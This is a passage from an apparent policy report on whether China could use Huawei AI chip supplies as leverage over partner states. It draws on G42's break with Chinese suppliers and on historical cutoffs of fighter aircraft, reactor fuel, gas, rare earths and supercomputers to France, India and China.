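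If companies in the five countries under the November 2026 rule soon start ordering Huawei chips or renting from Huawei's cloud, and similar companies in countries without the rule do not, licensing is probably the reason. Slow licensing could have this effect even if Washington eventually approves most applications, because a company that has promised to open a data centre next year cannot wait indefinitely.

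### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

In one well-documented case, the United States, as a chip supplier, changed the conduct of a partner, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so putting pressure on the company was close to putting pressure on the state.

G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to China, and The New York Times reported in November 2023 that they had privately pressed Sheikh Tahnoon to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The United States had started requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates that year, so it could refuse G42 the hardware it needed most.

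The next month, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. He said it could not deepen its work with American partners while still doing much with Chinese ones. By February 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. Another Abu Dhabi investment company, Lunate, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so Abu Dhabi as a whole may have given up less than G42 did.

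G42 received American investment before it got most of its chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped develop. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the department moved the Emirates into the same export group as close American allies, which let G42 buy Nvidia and AMD chips without individual licences, according to Adeli.

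Almost two years passed between Peng's announcement and the large authorisation. Giving up one supplier before the other has committed is a serious risk, and G42 had few ways to speed up Washington's decision. Microsoft's investment probably reduced that risk, because it gave a powerful American company its own reasons to lobby for the licences.

Peng said publicly that G42 had to choose, and he connected the choice to its American partners, which is better evidence than the timing of events alone. But he had reason to say so because he was trying to reassure Washington. G42 might also have moved away from Huawei anyway, because Nvidia's chips were much better and it wanted to work with leading American developers such as OpenAI.

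American pressure also went beyond chips. In January 2024 the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, which could have cut it off from many other American products. The Emirates also rely on the United States for weapons and military protection. Access to chips was probably a major reason for G42's decision, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of Microsoft's investment and the wider relationship between the United States and the Emirates.

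Washington mainly wanted to change G42's suppliers and partners, and to keep American technology away from China. It did not try to slow the company's AI programme. Complying was attractive because G42 could then expand much faster. G42 would have gained much less by agreeing to use fewer chips or give up a particular military use.

### What China could copy

Some of these methods would work for Beijing. It could ask a partner to break with a rival supplier or to keep Huawei's technology away from certain organisations. If Huawei's staff ran the partner's cluster, they could help check that the partner complied. China could also combine chips with loans, trade or arms, as the United States combined them with investment and military protection. A partner company with close ties to its government, such as Sberbank, would be a natural target.

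China would find the reward harder to match. Huawei would need 70,000 of its 950DTs to equal the memory bandwidth of G42's 35,000 chips. Equaling their arithmetic performance would take about 236,000, nearly three-quarters of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Beijing could promise to deliver the chips later, but a partner would have more reason to doubt that promise than G42 had to doubt Washington's.

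Supplying AI chips gives China little leverage over a country that can buy American ones. The United States could pull G42 away from Huawei partly because it was selling the better product. If Beijing told Malaysia to choose between Huawei and Nvidia, Malaysia would probably choose Nvidia, partly because its commercial data centres outweigh its sovereign project by 200 to 1.

An embargoed state could not respond that way, so Beijing could make demands without offering it a better product than Nvidia's. But such a state may have few American suppliers left to abandon, so the demand that worked on G42 would be less useful. Beijing would more likely want something else, such as diplomatic support or a limit on how the partner uses AI, and G42's case is weak evidence of whether a partner would agree to that.

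The two governments also differ in how openly they apply pressure. The US government publishes most of its chip rules, and American officials, members of Congress and companies argue about them in public. Researchers can therefore trace what happened to G42 from the first warnings to the final licences, but quiet Chinese pressure through Huawei would be much harder to follow.

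## What suppliers of arms, nuclear technology, gas and rare earths gained by withholding them

Nobody has yet seen China cut off a partner's AI chips, but governments have withheld other vital goods for decades. Those cases show how quickly a cutoff hurts, how buyers respond and how often the supplier gets what it wants. Fighter aircraft resemble AI chips in that few countries can make them, they last for years, and they need parts and support from the maker.

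### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Under the shah, a close ally of the United States, Iran bought the F-14 Tomcat, then one of the most advanced American fighters. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that Iran received 79, along with pilot training and ten years of spare parts. The 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power, and the American technicians left. After Iranian students seized the American embassy that November, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

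The CIA's May 1980 memorandum *Iran* described Iranian ground crews already stripping some F-14s to repair others. It predicted that few, if any, would be fit to fly after the end of the year. Iraq invaded that September, and the F-14s fought throughout the eight-year war. Iran claims that they destroyed at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, 55 of them confirmed, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*.

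Iran's working F-14 fleet did shrink, however. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimated that 30 of Iran's 76 F-14s were operational in September 1980, but only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 in July 1984. Iran had lost just six in the war, so poor maintenance and missing parts explain most of the decline. Air & Space's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian pilots, gives much higher figures of 40 operational aircraft in 1984 and 25 in 1986. It blames a shortage of technicians more than a shortage of parts.

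The CIA's figures imply a decline of 17% to 25% a year and the pilots' about 21%, though the two accounts may define "operational" differently. The earlier illustration for AI chips assumed that a partner without spare parts would lose 20% of its chips a year. That figure may be too high, because wartime flying is harder on aircraft than steady use is on chips.

Iran's success in finding parts depended on how many other people used them. It could easily buy tyres and seats, and it bought some electronics at inflated prices. It got parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by registering the aircraft as civilian. F-14 parts were almost impossible to find, because only the United States had them. Smugglers can find Nvidia chips fairly easily because they have many civilian users. A partner state would have more trouble smuggling Huawei parts, because nearly all of Huawei's customers are in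 China.

Replacing the whole fleet was even harder. By 1984, possible deals to buy fighters from Libya and China had fallen through, and the CIA judged that Iran would need at least three to five years to build an effective air force even if it found a seller.

The United States tried to use Iran's need for military parts to get the American hostages freed. In October 1980 Carter offered Iran $150 million in aircraft parts and other equipment that the shah's government had already ordered. An Iranian intermediary had recently produced a detailed list of the parts Iran wanted, mostly for its F-14s and older F-4s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offering Arms for Hostages*, whose writer took part in the contacts with the intermediary. Iran never acknowledged Carter's offer, even though Iraqi troops were on its territory. It released the hostages in January 1981 under a settlement that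 unfroze Iranian assets but supplied no arms.

Iran's internal politics probably explain much of this. Factions were competing for power, and anyone who struck a deal with Washington risked being attacked for it. Iran needed parts, but no leader had both the wish and the authority to accept Washington's terms.

The cutoff also created a lasting problem for Washington. American investigators pursued smugglers of F-14 parts for decades, and after the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon shredded them to keep the parts from Iran. Iran meanwhile learned to make some parts itself, which helped its missile and drone programmes. About ten of its F-14s could still fly when Israeli air strikes hit the fleet in March 2026, 47 years after the Americans left.

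### Pakistan's F-16s after 1990

In the early 1980s the United States sold Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters, partly to win its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed military aid and sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. President George H. W. Bush suspended military aid in October 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales to Pakistan* (2009). The suspension stopped the delivery of another 28 F-16s.

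Pakistan had paid $658 million for the 28 F-16s, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Repay Pakistan for Undelivered F-16s* (1998). But according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record, Pakistan paid about $650 million for 17 of them and American taxpayers paid for the other 11. Pakistan's contracts also made it liable for storage costs for equipment the United States would not deliver, until the U.S. Code's *Assistance to Pakistan* allowed the president to waive the charge.

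In a December 1998 settlement, the United States agreed to pay Pakistan $326.9 million and provide goods worth $140 million, including $60 million in wheat. With an earlier repayment of $157 million, Pakistan recovered about 95% of its money after eight years, not counting interest. A partner that pays Huawei in advance would run the same risk, but could reduce it by paying on delivery.

The cutoff did not achieve its purpose. Pakistan kept its nuclear programme and tested bombs in May 1998, seven months before the settlement. Its leaders regarded the bomb as protection against India, a larger neighbour with nuclear weapons of its own, and valued it far more than the 28 fighters.

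Pakistan could also get weapons from China. Chinese arms deliveries to Pakistan rose sharply between 1990 and 1996, according to *Armed by China* (Upadhyaya, 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. It uses figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks transfers of major weapons. Chinese weapons were a poor replacement at first. China supplied mostly less advanced equipment during the Cold War and began to offer comparable systems only in recent years, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023).

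Pakistan has since come to depend on China, which supplied 80% of its imported weapons in 2021–25, up from 73% in the previous five years, according to SIPRI figures reported by the Tribune. Pakistan now builds some Chinese designs under licence, which keeps part of the work in the country but ties its factories to Chinese technology. China has reason to treat Pakistan carefully, because Pakistan takes 61% of Chinese arms exports. No AI chip buyer outside China is nearly as important to Huawei as Pakistan is to China's arms exporters.

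The United States resumed large arms sales to Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism. In 2006 Pakistan signed agreements for more than $3.5 billion of American arms, including new F-16s, although it still had its nuclear weapons.

The United States has had more success controlling how Pakistan uses aircraft it already owns. American contractors in Pakistan monitor its use of F-16s, under rules that seem to limit the newer ones to fighting insurgents and terrorists, according to Dawn's *US releases $397m for monitoring programme of Pakistan's F-16s*. Pakistan has reason to accept the monitors because it still needs American help. Dawn's *US package to modernise F-16 fleet till 2040, say analysts* reports that a later $686 million package of upgrades, parts and training would keep the fleet flying for at least 15 more years.

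### What studies of many arms cases found

Two famous failures are too few to show how often such pressure works. *Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) covers 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to change a recipient's behaviour. It tests 16 possible reasons for success or failure with logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay the same.

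The attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States offered promises or rewards, and when it supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms. They also succeeded more often when they concerned foreign policy, when the recipient had a civilian government, and in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was greater. The effect of supply share supports Hirschman's view that dependence creates influence. The effect of rewards suggests that China might get more by moving a helpful partner up Huawei's queue than by stopping deliveries to an unhelpful one.

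Sislin's list includes only attempts that left some record, so it misses cases where states complied because they expected pressure. The United States may also have avoided applying pressure in cases that looked hopeless, which would make arms seem a better tool than they are.

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, looked at the whole relationship instead of single attempts. They used records of events between governments to measure how cooperatively each recipient behaved towards the United States. Because aid and cooperation may each affect the other, they estimated both effects together. They also accounted for the United States' non-random choice of recipients and for how far each recipient already shared US preferences.

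The Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* summarises a study that found that, with limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation with the United States. It also reports that recipients cooperated less between 1990 and 2004 than governments that got no military aid. Washington tended to cut aid after a government became more cooperative and raise it after one became less so.

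The summary attributes this pattern to "reverse leverage". The United States gives most to governments whose bases, intelligence or oil it needs, and those governments know it cannot easily replace them. Russia might resist Chinese pressure for the same reason. But the study measures general cooperation, so a supplier might still win a particular concession from an otherwise uncooperative partner.

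Later work pays more attention to what recipients do. In *Arms for influence?*, Spindel (2023) uses American archives to argue that weaker allies often gain leverage over their supplier. An ally complains publicly that its patron is abandoning it, and the patron sends more arms because it fears that other allies will lose confidence. Spindel finds that the tactic worked for Taiwan during the Cold War but not for Pakistan, and argues that it works better for allies with a record of loyalty. China might be less exposed to such complaints because it has few formal allies, but Huawei's other customers would also hear them.

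Buyers sometimes stay with a supplier they depend on. *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship* (Johnson 2020) examines changes of supplier for major weapons from 1955 to 2007 and finds that the effect of dependence varies with the kind of exporter and weapon. Heavily dependent buyers may stay partly because an exporter that exploited them could frighten its other customers.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, examines what clients do after a supplier cuts them off. A client can comply, bargain, endure the loss or diversify its suppliers. Its choice depends on whether it has another source and whether it thinks the supplier cares about its security. The dissertation tests this on Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981, using documents from six supplier countries. By this reasoning, a state with no source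 of AI chips but China could only comply or endure the loss, and it would be more inclined to endure if it doubted that Beijing cared about its security.

Turkey's response to American pressure has depended on how much it was asked to give up. When Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975 over Turkey's occupation of part of Cyprus, Turkey kept its troops there and began building its own arms industry. The Stimson Center reports that foreign suppliers' share of Turkey's military equipment has since fallen from 70% to 30%. Turkey later bought a Russian air defence system against American wishes but left it switched off, for fear of further sanctions and of losing Western aircraft. This was a much smaller concession than withdrawing from Cyprus would have been.

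### Soviet experts and Russian reactor fuel

China was once the dependent partner. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help it build nuclear weapons and promised a sample atomic bomb. Moscow broke that promise in June 1959, as the two governments quarrelled over ideology and how to deal with the United States. In July 1960 it announced it would withdraw all its experts from China. About 1,400 left within weeks, many taking their plans with them, and Moscow cancelled hundreds of contracts and joint projects.

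The withdrawal caused immediate problems because Chinese factories had half-installed machinery that nobody there fully understood. No other country would supply nuclear weapons technology. But the experts could not take back the equipment already delivered or what Chinese engineers had learned. Much of the machinery for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, had arrived. Chinese engineers got the plant working, and China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964.

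Moscow had set no clear condition that Beijing could meet for the experts' return. It gained no political concession and ended up with a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. When it offered to send experts again in late 1963, Beijing refused. The episode shows how much know-how a partner can keep if its own staff have worked closely with the supplier's. It also gave Chinese leaders early experience of how a partner reacts to such pressure.

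A fuel cutoff would take longer to affect countries with Russian-designed reactors. These reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies, whereas most Western designs use square ones, so for years Russia was almost the only supplier. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store spare fuel. The owner would therefore have time to respond, but not enough to design new fuel and get regulators to approve it.

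The American company Westinghouse needed many years to become a dependable second source of reactor fuel. The Czech plant at Temelín used its fuel from 2000, but some assemblies bent and twisted, and the plant returned to Russian fuel in 2010. Ukraine began testing Westinghouse assemblies in 2005, found damage in 2012 and waited for a redesign. It bought more Westinghouse fuel after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so it could stop ordering Russian fuel when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

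Russia benefited from Europe's dependence on its nuclear fuel without cutting off the supply. In 2022 the European Union banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not nuclear fuel, partly because several members could not quickly replace it. Partners that rely on Huawei might show similar restraint toward China even if China never threatens them.

### Russian gas

Gas is much harder to do without, because heating and power stations burn it continuously and pipelines tie buyers to particular sellers. In January 2006 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut supplies to Ukraine after demanding a price rise from $50 to $230 per thousand cubic metres. The two sides settled within four days on about $95. In January 2009 another dispute stopped all Russian gas crossing Ukraine for two weeks, leaving parts of south-eastern Europe without heating.

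Karen Smith Stegen's *Deconstructing the "energy weapon"* (2011) sets out the conditions for turning energy into political power. A government must control the country's energy resources and the routes to its customers, then use threats, price rises or cutoffs for political ends. The customer must then give in. Stegen argues that people often overlook this last condition, and that Russia had won fewer political concessions than many Europeans feared.

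Russia's clearest political gain came from a gas discount. In April 2010 Ukraine extended the lease on Russia's naval base in Crimea by 25 years, to 2042. In return, Russia cut its gas price by up to $100 per thousand cubic metres, a saving the two governments valued at about $40 billion over ten years. The 2009 dispute had left Ukraine with an expensive contract, which made the discount more attractive. This fits Wagner's argument that a seller can take its advantage as money or as political concessions, and Sislin's finding that rewards work better.

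Russia's arrangement with Ukraine lasted four years, until Russia seized Crimea and cancelled the gas discount. Ukraine arranged to buy gas from its western neighbours and stopped buying directly from Russia in November 2015.

Russia tried a much larger cutoff in 2022. After European governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow demanded that they pay for gas in roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April when they refused, then reduced flows through its main pipeline to Germany in stages until they stopped in early September. The price of gas in Europe briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis.

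Several large companies, including Germany's Uniper and Italy's Eni, gave in and adapted to Russia's new payment system. But European governments continued to arm Ukraine and kept their sanctions, because they considered these policies vital. They filled their gas stores, bought liquefied gas by ship and cut consumption. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to 15% in 2023, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

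### China's rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are the best evidence of how Beijing itself uses its position as the dominant supplier. Manufacturers need small amounts of these 17 metals for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and electronics. In 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's supply.

That September, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, Japanese traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped their rare-earth shipments. Japan released the captain on 24 September. Beijing denied that there was an embargo, and nobody has published an order for one.

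The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), doubted that China had singled out Japan. He would have expected an embargo to reduce rare earth imports at every port, but Japanese customs data did not show this. In July, before the collision, China had also sharply cut its export quotas for all countries. An unwritten instruction that some ports followed more strictly than others could produce the same data, so the dispute remains open.

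Even if Beijing did stop the shipments, the stoppage was probably not the main reason Japan released the captain. Japanese companies had stocks, and most factories would not have run out within a few days. China had also suspended high-level meetings and detained four Japanese workers. Shipments reportedly remained disrupted until November, long after the captain's release, which is odd if the only purpose of the disruption was to free him.

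The episode weakened China's hold on the Japanese market. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and Japanese manufacturers found ways to use less of the scarcest metals. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to 60% over the following decade. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas, and China abolished them.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, Beijing openly restricted exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made with them by requiring licences. The rule applied to every country, and officials were slow to approve applications. By May, China's magnet exports were about 75% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped work at a factory in Chicago, and Suzuki halted production of one model in Japan. Applicants also had to describe how they would use the magnets, which gave Chinese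 officials detailed information about foreign manufacturers.

This time China won specific concessions. In early July, after talks in London, Washington lifted new restrictions on selling China chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Beijing announced wider rare-earth controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met later that month. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and lowered one of its tariffs. The United States was also putting pressure on China during these negotiations, so the outcome cannot be attributed to rare earths alone.

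Withholding rare earths also had a drawback for China, because it pushed America to invest in its own supply. In July 2025 the American defence department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Developing that supply takes years, so China could keep using its advantage in the meantime.

The United States and Japan were rivals of China in these disputes, and Beijing may treat partners differently. In early 2003 China reportedly stopped its oil pipeline to North Korea, a partner, for three days, blaming a technical fault, shortly before North Korea joined talks in Beijing about its nuclear programme. Neither government has confirmed that the two events were connected. If they were, Beijing chose a short interruption that it could deny was deliberate, and a supplier of scarce AI chips could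 easily do the same.

### AI chips beside the older goods

The table gives rough judgements for a buyer that loses its main supplier. It separates chips the buyer owns from computing it rents.

| Good | How soon a cutoff hurts | Can the buyer store it? | Need for the maker's help | Other sources | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned AI chips | Months to years | Yes, but newer chips soon outclass them | High for new models, lower for old ones | American makers or the grey market | Months with an American licence, otherwise years |
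| Rented computing | Minutes | No | Complete | Other clouds, if they accept the customer | Days to months |
| Fighter aircraft | Months to years | Yes, with spare parts | High | Several countries, but rarely for the same parts | Three to five years or more |
| Nuclear experts | At once for unfinished work | Only as trained staff and documents | Complete until local staff learn | Very few | About four years for China's bomb |
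| Reactor fuel | A year or more | Yes | Moderate | One or two makers | Many years for a new design |
| Pipeline gas | Days to weeks in winter | For part of a winter | Low | Other pipelines or shipped gas | One to three years |
| Rare-earth magnets | Weeks to months | Yes, cheaply | Low | Few makers outside China | Several years |

Fighter aircraft are the best comparison for chips that a partner owns, because both keep working after a cutoff but in falling numbers. However, chips can become outdated faster. Iran's F-14s were still useful in the 1980s because Iraq's aircraft had not improved much, whereas an AI chip can fall far behind within three years. Chips also have fewer sellers. The United States, the largest arms exporter, had only 42% of the world market in 2021–25 (SIPRI 2026), so an air force that loses one supplier usually has several others to ask.

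Gas is closer to rented computing, because both are used as they are supplied. A cloud customer has no stores to draw on, but it needs no new pipeline, so it can recover faster than a gas buyer if it has kept copies of its data and models and another provider will accept it.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with oil instead, drawing on the agreements that gave American and British companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the 20th century. The paper acknowledges an important difference between the two cases, since the oil companies came to buy a resource the host country already had, while AI companies offer to provide one. Several oil-producing states eventually took over their wells, but a partner that seized a Huawei data centre would get the machines without the ability to make more.

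China's rare-earth restrictions are the best evidence of Beijing's methods, such as licences that it can approve slowly and disruptions that it can deny causing. But Beijing could probably gain less from withholding AI chips. The whole world depended on Chinese rare earths, and a shortage of cheap magnets stopped expensive car factories within weeks, whereas most countries can do without Huawei's chips. China also had plenty of rare earths to sell when it restricted exports, so it could offer to restore the supply quickly, but Huawei is short of chips.

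## How France, India and China responded when refused computers

The United States has withheld computers from other countries since the 1960s, often to slow their work on nuclear weapons. France, India and China all built their own machines, but much of this work began before the refusals, and all three countries kept using American parts or machines. Their cases therefore do not prove that refusal makes a country self-sufficient, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

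### France and the Control Data 6600

In April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's government adopted *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (The White House, 1964), which opposed new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control. France had tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and wanted a hydrogen bomb. Its Atomic Energy Commission, the CEA, was interested in the largest new American computers, including Control Data's 6600, then the fastest in the world. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk asked whether blocking two computer sales would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013).

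Part of the ban lasted less than 18 months. In October 1966 the two countries' finance ministers agreed that the CEA's civilian side could buy American machines, though the ban on its weapons division remained. The civilian side acquired a 6600 a year later.

In 1966, France also launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a national computer industry. The refusal strengthened the case for it, but French officials already had reason to worry about Bull, the country's main computer maker, which was in financial trouble. The American company General Electric took control of Bull in 1964. Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022) cites a government paper on Bull from January 1964, 16 months before the refusal.

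The plan did not produce a replacement for the 6600. Its new company, CII, concentrated on medium-sized business computers, and its proposal for a very large one stayed vague. Mounier-Kuhn compares CII's Iris 80 to the IBM 360/60, a mid-range model, whereas the CEA had been interested in the top models of that IBM range. Internet-in-a-Box's *Iris 80* describes the machine as the successor to an American design that CII had imported or built under licence.

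French users kept buying American computers. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe, and 32 machines from Control Data. Air defence officers kept their IBM systems by arguing that replacing them would endanger national security, as Mounier-Kuhn explains in *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*. The government made civilian air traffic controllers switch to CII's incompatible machines. In the mid-1970s it merged CII into a partly American-owned company.

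The ban probably had little effect on France's hydrogen bomb. Pierre Billaud, who directed the laboratory that designed French nuclear weapons, recalls that it already had an IBM Stretch, an earlier American supercomputer. In 1965 the head of its fusion branch wanted all the available computing power for a new simulation program, but Billaud thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to compress the bomb's fuel before heating it. A faster computer might have helped the team try more designs, but it could not have solved that problem. A colleague, Michel Carayol, found the solution in April 1967, and France tested the bomb in August 1968.

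Washington later considered what it could get in return for lifting the ban. In 1975 France wanted Control Data's newer 7600 for its weapons division, and some American officials suggested selling it only if France signed the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Others wanted France to adopt a stricter policy on nuclear exports in return. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that France was very unlikely to sign the treaty for a single computer, and that the sale probably gave Washington too little leverage to change French export policy.

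By 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger favoured approving the computer sale to France. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal might slow the French programme somewhat but would not stop it. France could try to combine several less advanced American computers it already owned. A partner with a large stock of older AI chips could respond to a Chinese refusal in much the same way.

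Kissinger had more hope of influencing France by giving it help a little at a time. President Richard Nixon had secretly begun helping France develop missiles in 1970. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes Kissinger's plan to "whet their appetites" with small disclosures and keep control over each new one. China could likewise ration chips or engineers to influence a partner.

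### India and the Cray X-MP

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker machines took more than 150. American officials worried that India would use it for weapons or let the Soviet Union study it. After a year of deadlock, they had reportedly just dropped their demands for American operators and surprise inspections. India had also considered a Japanese machine, but the US and Japan had agreed on rules for competing over the sale.

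The Indian government signed a contract for a Cray X-MP/14 on 5 May 1988, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). The computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* says that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research.

These conditions seem to have worked. In 1992 the Times of India reported that Indian engineers had been unable to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles. The Cray was easy to guard because it was one machine in one building. Huawei staff running a partner's cluster could enforce similar limits, at least while they controlled access. But Washington's restrictions did not stop the work it had barred from the Cray altogether, because Indian nuclear and defence laboratories built their own computers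 for it.

The best-known Indian machine is PARAM. According to Business Standard, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked in 1986–87 for a project on parallel computing, which divides a calculation among many processors. India had not yet signed the Cray contract. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* lists delays in getting a Cray and confidence in India's own engineers as major motives. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with 375 million rupees for three years. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and delivered the full PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, in August 1991.

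A second Cray sale to India fell through in December 1992, more than a year after C-DAC had delivered PARAM, though some accounts confuse that failure with this history. Cray had built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India gave up after American officials spent two years arguing about safeguards. A Washington Post article from March 1993, reproduced in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), says India paid for its own supercomputers because it was tired of licensing battles, which can be true only of the earlier battles.

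PARAM 8000 could in theory perform about a billion calculations a second, roughly five times as many as the single-processor Cray in New Delhi. Patnaik says it managed 100 to 200 million on real programs. That made it at best about as fast as the Cray, whose basic design dated from 1982. The Post's report that a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray is probably based on theoretical speeds.

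India got this result cheaply. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that PARAM cost 370 million rupees and took 300 person-years of work, while one advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. Other Indian machines cost much less. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that Flosolver's designers at the National Aerospace Laboratories said it equalled the weather centre's Cray for 5 million rupees, a fortieth of what India had paid for the Cray. By then the Cray was an old machine, and ordinary processors had become much faster.

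C-DAC kept its costs down by importing the chips, the hardest part of the computer to make. It designed the machine itself and wrote more than a million lines of software. The first chips came from the British company Inmos. When they proved too slow in 1992, C-DAC switched to Intel's i860, and the next PARAM used an American SPARC processor. The United States had restricted exports of complete supercomputers, but India could still buy the processors to build a substitute.

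The Post quotes Lisa Kjaer of Cray as saying the American government had created a competitor, and PARAM did find 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. The newspaper also quotes Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons and thought the policy was vindicated because it forced India to build its own supercomputer. His view is stronger if the aim was to keep the best machines out of India, since PARAM was far weaker than Cray's newest models.

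India returned to American suppliers when it could. In 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute (The Washington Post, *Made in America*, 1998). In January 2018 India's two fastest computers were both Crays, one of them at the weather centre that had received the X-MP (Feldman, *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers*, 2018).

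### China from Tianhe-2 to Ascend

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, using Intel processors and accelerators. Its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to upgrade it with newer Intel accelerators. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to the university and three supercomputing centres, saying they were involved in work on nuclear explosives. It also refused Intel a licence for the upgrade.

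The university replaced the Intel accelerators with its own Matrix-2000, which performed about 2.4 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 3 trillion for the Intel chip it had wanted. The upgraded machine entered the world rankings in June 2018, about three years later than planned. It reached roughly the intended speed but still used Intel's ordinary processors.

Another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, had taken first place in June 2016 with 40,960 Chinese processors. The American refusal did not start the project, although many people saw the machine as China's reply because it appeared 16 months later. Designing a processor and building a machine of that size takes years, and an earlier Sunway computer had used Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal may have made officials more eager to rely on Chinese processors.

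TaihuLight was 2.7 times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the test used for the rankings, which mostly measures arithmetic. On a second test that depends more on memory, it was only about two-thirds as fast as Tianhe-2. China had built very fast processors but given them too little memory bandwidth, and it used imported chips to help connect them. Memory is also a weakness of Huawei's AI chips today.

Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology. TSMC made the chips until 2020, when the US government extended the restrictions to TSMC's work for Huawei.

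American export controls later brought Huawei customers as well. The October 2022 rule aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*. Chinese companies that could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips had more reason to use Huawei's Ascend chips, though the controls also made those chips harder to produce.

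Seven years after the first restrictions, Huawei is still years behind Nvidia and relies partly on foreign memory chips. China has come further than any other country under such controls, with a huge home market and long experience in electronics, and few of its partners have either.

### Whether refusal makes countries self-sufficient

Refusal does not always lead to self-sufficiency, as the Soviet Union shows. Western governments restricted its access to computers for four decades. Though it had excellent mathematicians, a large electronics industry and a military willing to pay, its leaders chose in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360, which tied much of Soviet computing to an American design. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990) reports that the US government licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes for analysing the safety of Soviet nuclear reactors.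 The company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union.

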